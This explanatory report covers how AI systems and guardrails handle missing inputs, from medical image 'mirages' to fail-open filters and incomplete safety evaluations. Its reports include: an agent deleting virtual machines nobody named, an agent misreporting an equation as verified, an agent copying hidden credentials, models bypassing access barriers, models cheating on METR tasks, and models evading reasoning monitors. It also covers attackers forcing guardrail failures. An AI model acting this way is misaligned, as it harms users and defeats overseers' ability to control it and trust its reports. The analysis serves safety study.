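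Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests for the same problem under the name "input hallucinations". *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its results, describes two sets of 500 prompts. One set asks for work that requires tools the model doesn't have, such as reading a file or querying a database. The other refers to missing attachments or contains unfilled blanks. Testing the two separately is sensible, because GPT-5.2 got much worse when images were missing but hardly changed when browsing tools were broken.

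### Medical images that never arrive

Outside the companies, researchers have mostly studied this problem in medicine, where an invented answer could affect a patient's treatment. *Hearsay* (2026) lists ways a scan can fail to reach a model in a clinic. The software may not retrieve it, the patient's electronic record may be linked without the scan, or an AI agent may pass on only a description of the patient.

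Mohammad Asadi of Stanford University and colleagues use the term "mirage" for a model's description of an image it never received. According to The Decoder, the leading models they tested reached 70 to 80 per cent of their usual benchmark results without the images, and some newer versions produced mirages more often than older ones. Live Science reports that the models also produced clinical findings for absent images, and that the work had not yet been peer-reviewed. Asadi told Live Science that models "could make very rare, very specific things up", so a detailed description does not prove that the model received an image.

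*Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) found the same in four models that answered Italian clinical questions. One question about a heart attack came with an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. When the researchers replaced the recording with a blank image, several models confidently described features of the missing recording that matched whichever answer they had chosen. The models seemed to pick an answer first, perhaps from clues in the text, and then supply visual evidence for it. Their explanations were equally confident with and without the real image, so a doctor could not tell from that confidence whether the model had seen it.

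*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) measured how many right answers survive when the X-ray is removed. The questions asked whether a particular finding was present. The table shows the share of each model's correct answers that stayed correct without an image, and how often the model then answered "Yes":

| Model | Correct answers kept | "Yes" answers |
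|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 42.4% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.3% | 30.5% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.0% | 1.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Declined every question | – |

Mistral's model kept most of its correct answers without the X-rays because it almost always answered "No", which is right whenever the finding is absent. A hospital that measured accuracy only with the X-rays attached would not discover how little the images contributed. Gemma's behaviour shows that a model can consistently decline to answer when it has no image.

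The researchers also replaced every X-ray with the same image of random noise or the same photograph of a cat. Each system turned out to have a default answer that no one had chosen, like the decision trees of Singh and colleagues. The models that normally used the X-rays answered "No" whenever they answered at all. To a doctor, "No" means the patient does not have the finding, so an unreadable image produced a false all-clear, much as a score of 0 did in the photograph filter. A system that used only the image, without the text of the question, made the opposite error and answered "Yes" for 77 per cent of the noise images and 84 per cent of the cats.

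Gemma declined 1,599 times when shown the cat, usually saying "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest", but only 840 times when shown noise. A faulty scanner's output looks more like noise than like a cat, so a test that only removes the image can overstate how well a model handles damaged images.

Invented diagnoses may also disadvantage some groups of patients. *Hearsay* found that diagnoses given without an image varied with the demographic details in the text. The differences were consistent in direction with disparities that earlier researchers had documented in chest X-ray classifiers and other systems. If the scan is missing, the model may have little information about the patient beyond these details, so its diagnosis can reflect the patient's group and nothing about the patient's body.

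### Noticing a gap without abstaining

*Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) suggests that language models can notice that an image is missing and still answer questions about it. In the study, a model received 60 questions from an Italian state medical examination, with a blank image in place of the real one. It pointed out the blank image on 35 questions but abstained on only 4 to 6. On about 30 questions, therefore, it pointed out the blank image and still gave a diagnosis.

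The researchers then checked whether pressure would expose the diagnoses that had no image behind them. A doctor might hope so, because a person who has made something up often backs down when challenged. They used two kinds of pressure, one that expressed doubt without giving a reason and one that claimed a consensus for a different answer. The table shows how many of the model's diagnoses each one overturned:

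| Pressure | With the real image | With a blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt without a reason | 62.5% | 51.8% |
| Invented consensus | 94.4% | 98.1% |

The model gave in to the invented consensus almost every time, whether or not it had seen the image. When challenged with doubt alone, it defended diagnoses based on a blank image slightly more firmly than those based on a real one, though the difference was barely statistically significant. Asking "Are you sure?" therefore doesn't reveal whether the model saw anything.

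Of the 100 answers that changed under pressure, 99 changed for the worse. The few abstentions also turned into answers, so a user who insists on an answer will probably get one. With 60 questions, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 35 remarks and at most 6 abstentions is too wide to be chance.

OpenAI reports similar behaviour from GPT-5.6 Sol in a test where the model's tools stop working. Another model monitored Sol's written reasoning for signs of deception, and OpenAI reviewed cases the monitor missed. In those cases, Sol's reasoning stated that the tools were unavailable, but often described the failure as temporary or included a plan to disclose it. The final reply could still present unverified work as finished. A monitor that reads only the reasoning cannot catch this, because the deception appears only in the reply.

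If a model writes "the image appears blank" and then "Answer: C", a program that looks for the letter records a C. The operator therefore has to check that the final answer changes when the input is missing, not just that the model mentions the problem.

### Agents that fill a gap and act

An agent's guess can do more harm than a chatbot's because the agent acts on it. OpenAI gives three examples from its staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol.

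In the first, a user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers on a remote server). The agent could not find machines with those names where it looked, so it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on them. It later acknowledged that work on one of them might have been lost. This is the most dangerous kind of default value, because the agent replaced a name it could not find with one the user had never given.

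In the second, the agent changed a research draft to falsely state that it had computed and verified an equation. When someone challenged this, the agent found that the script had simply been given the expected result. Anyone who relied on the draft would have seen a passed check and had no reason to repeat the calculation.

In the third case, a job could not read its files in cloud storage. The agent searched for hidden login credentials, copied them to another machine and restarted the job. The user had asked the agent to keep the job running but had not permitted it to move credentials. An agent that cannot read something may therefore try to gain access to it, which a chatbot with a missing attachment cannot do.

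OpenAI says that such behaviour is rare, though more frequent than with the previous model. It has since tested how agents respond to barriers such as "access denied" errors. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64 per cent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 19 per cent. Most of these situations had low stakes, and the tests lacked the outside controls that would stop many such attempts in practice. Even so, an operator cannot assume that an agent will stop when it cannot read a file.

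### The cost of declining too often

A model that stops to ask about every missing detail is also a poor tool, because needless questions waste the user's time. If someone asks for a birthday card for a colleague and doesn't give an age, the model should write the card without asking.

OpenAI treats excessive caution as a fault. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviours the company tracks. OpenAI later described this as a way of avoiding a task, in which the agent asks for permission even though it has everything it needs and no policy requires it to ask.

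Training against one fault can make the other worse. On HealthBench, a set of realistic conversations about health, GPT-5.4 asked for more information much less often than GPT-5.2 did. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 answered more precisely when the user had already given enough information, but was worse at asking when something might be missing. The overall scores do not show this trade-off, since they are nearly the same: 62.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 63.3 per cent for GPT-5.2.

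Asking for confirmation helps more when the model would otherwise go wrong often. OpenAI gave agents ambiguous tasks in simulated workplaces, with and without a policy that told them when to get the user's approval. The policy cut the share of tasks with harmful or unauthorised outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Most of Astra's remaining failures happened despite the policy, so more confirmations of the same kind would probably prevent few of them.

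A model should ask only when the answer could change the decision, which the same-decision probability measures. When it announced Astra, OpenAI claimed that the model fills routine gaps from context, asks when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for the user before consequential decisions. This is the right aim, but the claim comes from a product announcement, and the broken-search test checks only whether the model reports a gap, not whether it asks about the gaps that could change the outcome.

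Some users also want a guess. A shopkeeper whose sales chart failed to upload may still find it useful that toy sales usually peak in December. The model can honestly say this if it makes clear that it hasn't seen the chart. GPT-5.2's test would count such a reply as a failure, and a simple rule to abstain would forbid it.

A labelled guess is less useful if it only repeats what the user already knows. Suppose a doctor estimates from a patient's history that the chance of pneumonia is 30 per cent. She asks a model to read the X-ray, and the model correctly classifies 90 per cent of patients with pneumonia and 90 per cent of those without. If it reports pneumonia, the probability rises to 79 per cent. But if the X-ray never arrived and the model inferred pneumonia from the history she typed in, she has learned nothing, and the probability is still 30 per cent. Before she prescribes anything,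 she needs to know whether the model read the X-ray.

The label also has to reach whoever acts on the answer. A doctor can read the sentence "I have not seen the X-ray", but a program that extracts only the diagnosis will drop it.

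## What do deployed guardrails do when they fail to run?

A company that doesn't want to rely on a model's honesty can add a guardrail. But the guardrail is often another model on another server, so it can fail too. Its failure setting determines whether the system then allows unchecked content through (fails open) or blocks it (fails closed).

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, and its guardrail runs on 99.5 per cent of them. The chatbot handles the other 5,000 without the check if the guardrail fails open, and refuses them if it fails closed.

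Adding guardrails makes missing verdicts more common. If a request must pass three checks in series, and each fails independently for 0.1 per cent of requests, all three return a verdict for 0.999³, or about 99.7 per cent, of requests. At a million requests a day, about 3,000 lack at least one verdict. Running the checks in parallel saves time but doesn't change this figure, because each request still needs all three verdicts.

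Failures also tend to cluster. A guardrail that is down for 0.5 per cent of a day is down for about 7 minutes. If traffic during those minutes is three times its average, the outage affects 15,000 requests instead of 5,000. Retrying helps only when failures are scattered. If each attempt fails independently 0.5 per cent of the time, only 25 requests in a million fail twice, but during an outage the second attempt fails too.

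### Guardrails that let requests through

Microsoft filters the prompts and replies of the OpenAI models it hosts on Azure, its cloud service. If the filter is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering", according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* as of April 2026. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, from October 2024, describes the same behaviour.

An application can detect an unfiltered reply by checking for an error inside the field "content_filter_results", as Microsoft advises. In Microsoft's example, the error message is "The contents are not filtered". The reply still arrives with status code 200, which means success, and the example's "finish_reason" is "length", which is also a normal value for a reply that passed the filter. An application that checks only whether "finish_reason" is "content_filter", the value for a blocked reply, will treat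 an unfiltered reply as a clean one.

The 2024 example put the error in a field called "content_filter_result", without the final "s". If the service now uses only the newer name, an application based on the older example will miss the error.

OpenAI publishes a library called Guardrails that developers can put around a model. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart* as of February 2026, if a guardrail fails to run, the library by default continues and returns "tripwire_triggered=False", the same value as for a request that passed. Developers can switch on a strict mode that raises an error instead. The version for the TypeScript programming language had the same default in October 2025, according to OpenAI.

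This is the same mistake the photograph filter makes when it returns 0 for unreadable files, and it can last much longer than an outage. OpenAI's example of a failure is an invalid model name, so a typo in a configuration file could disable a check for months while every request appeared to pass.

OpenAI calls the default "Fail-Safe Mode" and the strict setting "Fail-Secure Mode". Saltzer and Schroeder used "fail-safe defaults" for the opposite policy. A developer who knows the older meaning might keep the default because they think it blocks.

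A library derived from OpenAI's keeps the default and the names but reports failures more clearly. In Mend's *Error handling*, the result of a guardrail that fails to run contains "execution_failed=True" as well as "enforcement_triggered=False". An application can use the first field to let a conversation continue but hold back a payment.

### Guardrails that block

Databricks, a data and AI company, offers a gateway, a server that sits between applications and AI models and uses a language model to check what passes between them. According to *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, which covers a beta version and was last updated in May 2026, the gateway blocks a request if the checker fails, times out or returns an unreadable verdict. Databricks' reason is that temporary failures of the checker should not let anyone bypass a safety or privacy policy.

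The gateway allows 15 seconds per attempt and up to two attempts, so a user may wait 30 seconds for a refusal. The error message names the guardrail that failed, and its code differs for a timeout, a lost permission and a real violation. The application can therefore ask the user to try again instead of reporting a violation.

Blocking by default turns small administrative mistakes into outages. If the employee who owns a custom guardrail loses access to its underlying model, every call to the guardrail fails, and the gateway blocks every request that needs it.

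Two other products used to fail open and have since changed. Acteon, which checks automated actions such as sending a message, failed open by default up to version 0.1.x. *LLM Guardrails* gives two reasons for the change. An operator who turns on a guardrail expects an action to stop if the check didn't run, and failing open rewards anyone who can make the check fail. It recommends failing open only if a missed action would do more harm than a bypass, for example when a check on internal messages is only advisory. It also advises operators to note in the configuration file that the choice was deliberate.

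According to API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, the company's AISIX gateway stopped failing open by default in version 0.11.0. Operators can still choose to fail open, and for most kinds of guardrail they can set this separately for requests and replies.

An upgrade can also change what an existing setting does. AISIX's filters for keywords and personal data used to ignore the "fail_open" setting, but newer versions apply it. If a company set it to "true" while it had no effect, these filters will let through requests they cannot read after the upgrade. API7 tells customers to review the setting before they upgrade.

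A plugin for Prisma AIRS, a security scanner from Palo Alto Networks, also blocks by default when a scan fails. cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide* shows that the plugin can store a record of the failure with the action "block" and the category "scan-failure", so later steps can distinguish it from a real detection. But the record also marks every specific danger, such as malicious code, as "false". A program that reads only those fields would treat the failed scan as one that had found nothing.

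The plugin also rejects any configuration that fails closed but lets the AI model decide whether to scan. If the model skips the scan during an outage, no scan fails, so nothing triggers the block.

The table compares the default settings:

| Product | Version or date | When the check fails | Sign of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure filter | April 2026 | Lets through | Error field in a "successful" reply |
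| OpenAI's library | February 2026 | Lets through | Same verdict as a pass |
| Mend's library | Undated | Lets through | "execution_failed=True" |
| Databricks' gateway | May 2026, beta | Blocks | Error code and guardrail's name |
| API7's gateway | 0.11.0 and later | Blocks | Failure tag in the error message |
| Acteon | After 0.1.x | Blocks | "LLM guardrail unavailable" |
| cdot65's plugin | Undated | Blocks | "scan-failure" |

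### Unreadable verdicts

A language model used as a checker can reply on time and still give no usable verdict. Databricks' gateway prompts its checker to return short structured text in which "flagged" is either true or false. If the checker adds an explanation, the gateway tries to extract the structured text from the reply and blocks the request if it cannot.

Customers can cause this failure themselves. Databricks warns them not to add instructions such as "respond with YES or NO", because these conflict with the format the gateway requires. A customer who ignores the warning could keep blocking harmless requests.

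The software company Mozilla.ai has a library that runs gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that judges text against a written policy. The model is meant to end its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". If the library finds neither word, it rejects the text and adds the label "parse_failure", as Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard* explains. Without the label, an operator might count these failures as violations and conclude that users had become more abusive.

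A checker's unreadable reply can also be evidence about the content. If a checker receives a violent text and replies "I can't help with that", it has returned no verdict, but the violence probably prompted the reply. An operator can estimate how often this happens by reading a sample of the unreadable replies.

### Releasing text before a verdict

Many chatbots display a reply while the model is still writing it. Checking the whole reply first would make the user wait, so guardrails often check it in pieces. By default, Microsoft holds back each piece until the filter has cleared it. Amazon Web Services does the same, according to its *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. Both companies also offer an asynchronous mode.

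In Microsoft's asynchronous mode, users see the text immediately and the filter checks it afterwards. The guardrail therefore fails open briefly even when it works. In *Content streaming*, Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, so a user could see roughly 170 words before the reply stops. The application then has to remove what it has already displayed.

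Microsoft recommends the default mode for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal development tools. In October 2024, customers needed Microsoft's approval to use the asynchronous mode, but now every customer can use it.

tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, a blog post for software engineers, calls it "theater" to retract text that someone has already seen. That is fair for a single insult. But if a model is writing out a long set of dangerous instructions, stopping it after 1,000 characters can still keep back the rest.

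Releasing text before it is checked lets users see a reply sooner. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a test of 20 requests in which users waited an average of 0.55 seconds for the first text with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it. The gain from releasing text unchecked is smaller than this difference, because checking each piece before releasing it is also faster than waiting for the whole reply.

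A delayed verdict may also never arrive. Microsoft's "check_offset" counter gives the position up to which the filter has fully checked the text. If text keeps arriving but the counter stops advancing, the application should assume the new text has no verdict.

AISIX holds back a streamed reply while checking it and, by default, blocks any reply that exceeds the storage limit. Operators can have AISIX release these replies instead. It then skips the final check and does not record a bypass, because it treats the release as the operator's choice.

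### Silent gaps

A failure setting applies only when the system tries to run a check. AISIX doesn't check files that applications upload or download through its Files routes, even if every guardrail is set to fail closed. Text that a guardrail would block in a chat message therefore passes through unchecked in an uploaded file.

This gap is not visible in the logs, where the record for a file has empty guardrail fields. API7 warns that an empty field does not confirm a check. This also applies to the field where AISIX records why a guardrail failed open. For some replies with damaged characters, AISIX checks an approximate version of the text and leaves that field empty.

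Checks can also miss part of a request. Databricks' checker receives only the text of the latest message. If a user sends a violent picture with a harmless sentence, the checker can return a valid verdict of "not flagged" without receiving the picture, and the guardrail's coverage would still appear to be 100 per cent. Microsoft says its filter does not apply to audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text.

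Error counts won't reveal any of these gaps, because no error occurs. An operator has to send something that the guardrail should block and see what happens. Klymok (2025) did this with an AI agent on Microsoft's platform and reported that none of the filter categories triggered. One user's report doesn't establish the cause, but without the test Klymok might have assumed the filters were working.

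### GOV.UK Chat

The team behind GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about public services, added a guardrail after testers provoked problematic answers. The team did not believe it could prevent all such answers by changing the model's instructions. Its decision record, *Output guardrails* (2024), compares a separate model call for each rule with one call for all the rules.

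The team chose a single call to GPT-4o, which checks each answer after the chatbot has written it. This was cheaper and faster, and it scored well on accuracy in tests. The team accepted that it would be less transparent and that the long, complex prompt might cause failures.

Whether a guardrail checks all its rules in one call or uses a separate call for each also affects how failures occur. If each call fails for 0.1 per cent of answers, five separate calls leave about 0.5 per cent of answers missing at least one verdict. A single call fails for only 0.1 per cent of answers, but those answers have no verdict on any rule.

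The team planned to watch for wrongly blocked answers, which would make the service less useful. It considered missed violations acceptable during a closed pilot, when few people could use the chatbot. The record does not cover what happens if the call fails, which is a separate decision. Blocking the answer in that case would probably do little harm, because the user can still read the guidance on the government's website, whereas wrong advice about a tax or benefit could cost them money.

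### The case for failing open

If a guardrail fails closed, the chatbot works only when both the model and the guardrail do. If the model is available 99.9 per cent of the time and the guardrail 99.5 per cent, the service is available about 99.4 per cent. tianpan.co describes a common kind of outage in which the model works all night but every request fails for 40 minutes because the safety classifier has timed out. A chatbot that receives a million requests a day, spread evenly, would refuse about 28,000 of them during such an outage.

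Most of those requests would be harmless. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and that a working filter catches 90 per cent of harmful requests. About 100 harmful requests a day get past the filter while it is working. If it fails at random for 0.5 per cent of requests, failing open lets through another 5 a day. Failing closed would stop those 5 but also refuse 4,995 harmless requests. An operator could stop about 10 more harmful requests a day by raising the filter's catch rate from 90 to 91 per cent.

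Other protections may also still be working. Many models can refuse harmful requests, and Microsoft monitors its service separately for abuse. If the model refuses 9 in 10 of the harmful requests that reach it, it answers only one every two days out of the 5 a day that go unchecked. But this assumes that the model does as well on the requests that the filter misses. The filter is most needed against people who have learned to get round the model's training, and monitoring cannot take back an answer that the model has already given them.

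### The case for failing closed

Some harms are so severe that even one unchecked request matters. Suppose that one request a day seeks help with a catastrophic attack. If the check fails at random on 0.5 per cent of requests, one such request goes unchecked about every 200 days. Failing closed would refuse about a million harmless requests in that time, which may be justified if a successful attack could kill many people. But failing closed removes only a small part of the risk if the filter misses 10 per cent of the harmful requests it does check, because it then lets one through about every 10 days.

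The argument for failing closed is much stronger if users can provoke failures. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 harmful requests come from people who can make the check fail on their own requests. If the system fails open, the number of harmful requests that get through rises from about 105 a day to about 194. If it fails closed, the number falls to about 90, because the system refuses every request whose check fails and attackers gain nothing by provoking a failure.

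Such an attack can be hard to notice. In this example, it raises the guardrail's failure rate only from 0.50 to 0.51 per cent. Acteon advises operators to watch errors first, because the share of requests that the guardrail denies may stay flat or fall during an attack. Its suggested alarm goes off above 0.1 errors per second. The example chatbot would have about 0.06 errors per second with or without the attack, so the alarm would not go off.

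Failures can also cluster when the service is busiest. According to tianpan.co, companies often give guardrails much less computing capacity than the main model, so a surge in traffic overwhelms the guardrail first. If the guardrail fails open, requests go unchecked when there are the most of them, and an attacker could hide among them.

Failing closed allows a different attack, in which someone could disrupt the chatbot by overloading the guardrail so that the service refuses everyone. tianpan.co also cites research in which attackers caused a widely used guard model to block more than 97 per cent of the requests they had tampered with. That guard model ran but returned the wrong verdict, so failing open would not have helped. The research is evidence that attackers can turn guardrails against users, but it does not show that failing closed is the wrong setting.

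### Do different settings for different harms settle it?

tianpan.co recommends choosing a setting for each part of a product according to the cost of a missed violation and the cost of an unnecessary refusal. This works well when each part can do only one kind of harm. During an outage, a shop's assistant could continue suggesting birthday presents but stop issuing refunds.

It works less well for a general chatbot, where the next message could ask for a poem or for help making a weapon. Suppose a profanity filter fails open, a weapons filter fails closed, and both depend on the same server. When the server goes down, the weapons filter blocks every message, so the profanity filter's setting makes no difference. To keep the chatbot running, the operator would have to put the weapons filter on a more reliable server or let messages through without the weapons check. If one part of a product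 is stricter than another but both give access to the same model, attackers will use the more lenient part.

It may help more to separate failures by cause. If the guardrail cannot read one message but works on others, refusing that message inconveniences one user and protects against messages made unreadable on purpose. Refusing everything when the whole guardrail is down inconveniences everyone. An operator might therefore block unreadable messages but let low-risk features continue during an outage. Someone could still cause an outage to get through, so those features must be ones whose misuse the operator can tolerate.

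Some products limit how customers can configure guardrail failures. In AISIX, the same "fail_open" setting covers both an unreachable checker and a request that the gateway cannot read. Databricks offers only two modes, one that blocks violations and fails closed and a test mode that lets everything through, so customers cannot choose a guardrail that blocks violations when it works but lets requests through when it fails.

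Many operators have never chosen whether a request should be blocked or allowed through when a guardrail fails. According to tianpan.co, almost no team can say which its guardrail does, because the answer usually depends on how a programmer happened to handle errors. A team can find out by making the checker fail in a test version of the product and sending a request. Acteon includes a simulated checker that always fails for this kind of test.

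## What should a developer conclude when the evaluation of a whole model cannot be read?

A failed guardrail affects one message or, in an outage, several thousand. Before releasing a model, a company also evaluates the whole model on hundreds or thousands of test tasks. The company uses the result to help decide which safeguards to give the model and whether to release it, so a gap in the result affects everyone who later uses the model.

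In most evaluations, some test runs go wrong. The test software may crash, a filter may delete the reply, or the model may find and copy the answer key. The developer then has to decide what the remaining runs show.

### Bounds on an incomplete result

Suppose a developer requires that a model give dangerous help in at most 5 per cent of test runs. It makes 1,000 runs and can read 950 of them. In 19 of those, the model gives dangerous help and fails. The failure rate depends on what the developer does with the other 50:

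| Treatment of the 50 unreadable runs | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 19 / 950 | 2.0% |
| Count them as passes | 19 / 1,000 | 1.9% |
| Count them as failures | 69 / 1,000 | 6.9% |

The failure rate for all 1,000 runs lies between 1.9 and 6.9 per cent, whatever happened in the unreadable ones. The 5 per cent limit falls inside this range, so the developer has not shown whether the model meets it. Reporting only the 2.0 per cent figure would hide this uncertainty.

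In general, if *f* of *n* runs fail and *u* are unreadable, the failure rate lies between *f*/*n* and (*f* + *u*)/*n*. The gap between these bounds is *u*/*n*, the share of runs the developer could not read. Making more runs doesn't narrow this gap. Ten thousand runs with the same proportions would reduce the sampling error, but the bounds would still be 1.9 and 6.9 per cent.

Recovering lost results narrows the bounds. If the developer finds a backup log for 20 of the 50 lost runs and none of those 20 failed, the upper bound falls to 49 in 1,000, and the model has met the limit in this test.

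The developer can also work out that the model breaks the limit only if at least 32 of the 50 unreadable runs failed. That is 64 per cent, or 32 times the rate among the readable runs. Such a rate is very unlikely if a power cut ended those runs, and 2.0 per cent is then a fair estimate of the failure rate. But 64 per cent is quite possible if a filter deleted the replies because they looked dangerous.

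Incomplete results can also lead a developer to rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model has 1,000 runs, all readable, and fails 30 of them. Its rate of 3.0 per cent looks worse than the first model's 2.0 per cent, but only the second model has met the limit.

### Three time horizons for one model

The bounds can be much further apart in practice. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time.

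The model often cheated. By METR's definition, a model cheats if it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR obtained three very different results, depending on how it scored these runs:

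| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure. This is a fair way to grade the work, since the model did not do the task as set. But a safety evaluation is meant to measure what the model can do, and a cheating run doesn't show that. Sol may have been unable to solve the task honestly, or it may have been able to but cheated anyway. The 11.3-hour result could therefore be too low. Counting the cheating runs as successes gives a result above 270 hours, which is probably too high and which METR considers far outside the range its tasks can measure.

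Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model with a long horizon, so it is a less neutral compromise than it may look. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

If a company required stricter security for models with a horizon above 40 hours, whether Sol needed it would depend on how cheating was treated. METR did not regard any of the three numbers as "a robust measurement".

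METR relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these, it concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. This is better than choosing one of the three numbers, but weaker than a direct measurement. The trend indicates what a model released at that time can usually do, so an evaluator relying on it could miss a sudden jump, which an evaluation should detect. The benchmark scores came from the company whose model METR was evaluating.

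OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The runs in which Sol cheated are little help in measuring its ability, but they provide a lot of information about its behaviour. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up, although it notes that the wording of the tasks can affect the rate. A developer that excludes these runs from the score should therefore still report how many there were.

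### Withdrawn and blank results

An evaluator can also abstain, as OpenAI did in April 2026 when it updated its report on GPT-5.4. The company had tested whether a second model, the monitor, could tell from GPT-5.4's written reasoning when GPT-5.4 was misbehaving. It compared the monitor's verdicts with those of a grader that judged separately whether the misbehaviour had occurred. On two groups of tests, Anti-Scheming and Memory, the monitor did substantially worse than it had with GPT-5.

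OpenAI read a sample of the disagreements and concluded that much of the decline probably came from the tests themselves:

- In Anti-Scheming, the monitor looked for anything suspicious, but the grader counted only one particular kind of failure. When the model tried something forbidden and then confessed, the grader sometimes recorded misbehaviour and the monitor did not.
- In Memory, the model received a hint that could bias its answer. Its reasoning often mentioned the hint and appeared to use it, so the monitor raised an alarm. The grader saw no bias in the final answer, and the test recorded a false alarm.

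OpenAI decided to drop both tests from future reports until it had improved their grading. A faulty grader is a good reason to abstain. But these were also the two tests with the worst declines, and OpenAI could not completely rule out that GPT-5.4's reasoning had exaggerated its use of the hint. GPT-5.4 also wrote much less reasoning on both tests than GPT-5 had, and monitors generally do better with more to read, so part of the decline may be real.

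Dropping bad results can also make a later model look better than it is. Suppose a company averages 13 tests, of which 11 score 0.80 and two score 0.50. The average is 0.75. Without the two low scores it rises to 0.80, although the model hasn't changed. The company can avoid a false improvement by dropping the same two tests from earlier models' averages.

In other evaluations, some of the results are missing. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) gave each of four models 1,200 prompts in six subjects and used software to score each reply on eight qualities, such as safety, reliability and privacy. A reply failed if its overall score was below 7 out of 10. Of the 4,800 expected replies, 524 were missing, mostly because a content filter had left GPT-5.2's replies about code and customer support empty or malformed. Verma and colleagues left GPT-5.2's results for those two subjects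 blank.

The table shows the percentage of replies that failed. The last column is the plain average of the four subjects in which all the models have a result:

| Model | Code | Customer support | Overall, as published | Four shared subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.1 | 0.5 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | – | 17.0 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.3 | 29.4 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 5.4 |

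Leaving the cells blank was better than entering zeros. But the published overall rates still aren't comparable, because the other models' rates include code and GPT-5.2's does not. By those rates, GPT-5.2 failed about one and a half times as often as Claude, but it failed three times as often on the four shared subjects.

The other three models failed most often on code. If GPT-5.2 was like them, its true overall failure rate is higher than 17 per cent. But those models seldom failed at customer support, so the filter did not remove only the subjects with the most failures.

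How much the blanks matter also depends on what the reader wants to know. A company that uses GPT-5.2 through the same filter won't see the blocked replies, although its customers may be left without an answer. Someone who wants to know how the model itself behaves is missing results for a third of the subjects.

### Why the dangerous cases go missing

The results missing from a safety evaluation are often the ones that matter most. Filters delete the replies that look most dangerous, and a more capable model is better at finding flaws in a test.

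Ordinary faults are also more likely to interrupt long tasks. If the test software has a 1 per cent chance of crashing in each hour, 99 per cent of one-hour runs finish, but only about 67 per cent of 40-hour runs do. Even if the crashes have nothing to do with the model, they remove a third of the runs that test its most advanced abilities. As with file types in the scanner example, the developer can correct for this by calculating a separate success rate for each task length. This correction doesn't work if the model crashes the software by trying to break into it.

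An evaluator should at least report an unreadable result as missing. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether content filters can decode disguised text, reports a case as "unmeasured" when its method gives no valid reading, rather than counting it as evidence that the filter decoded nothing.

A result can also be unreadable when every run finishes normally. Developers partly rely on monitors that search a model's written reasoning (its trace) for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that this works only if a model's reasoning and actions reveal what it is doing. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests, and showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested. Business Standard's *AI safety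 debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays claims by unnamed sources that some unreleased models have hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations. Where a model may do this, a trace without warning signs is weak evidence of good behaviour. METR found Sol's open misconduct somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it, and said that it could worry more about a later model that showed much less. If a developer has reason to doubt a model's traces, it should treat a clean trace as a missing result and also check what the model did. According to Mowshowitz, monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.

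### Treating an unproven danger as present

If an evaluation cannot settle whether a model is dangerous, the developer can assume it is and add the safeguards a dangerous model would need. This precautionary rating is a default value for the whole model.

OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model such a rating in August 2025. The company's system for tracking severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, rates a model High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met this threshold, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". The High rating activated the safeguards that the framework requires.

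One argument for this choice is that tests set only a lower bound on a model's abilities. OpenAI noted that better prompts, extra training or longer runs could bring out abilities that its tests of GPT-5.4 had missed. A model that scores just below a threshold may therefore have abilities above it. To show that the model is safe, the developer needs an upper bound, as with the 5 per cent limit.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protections if a model reaches a danger threshold, or if the company has not yet established that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. A model reaches the threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

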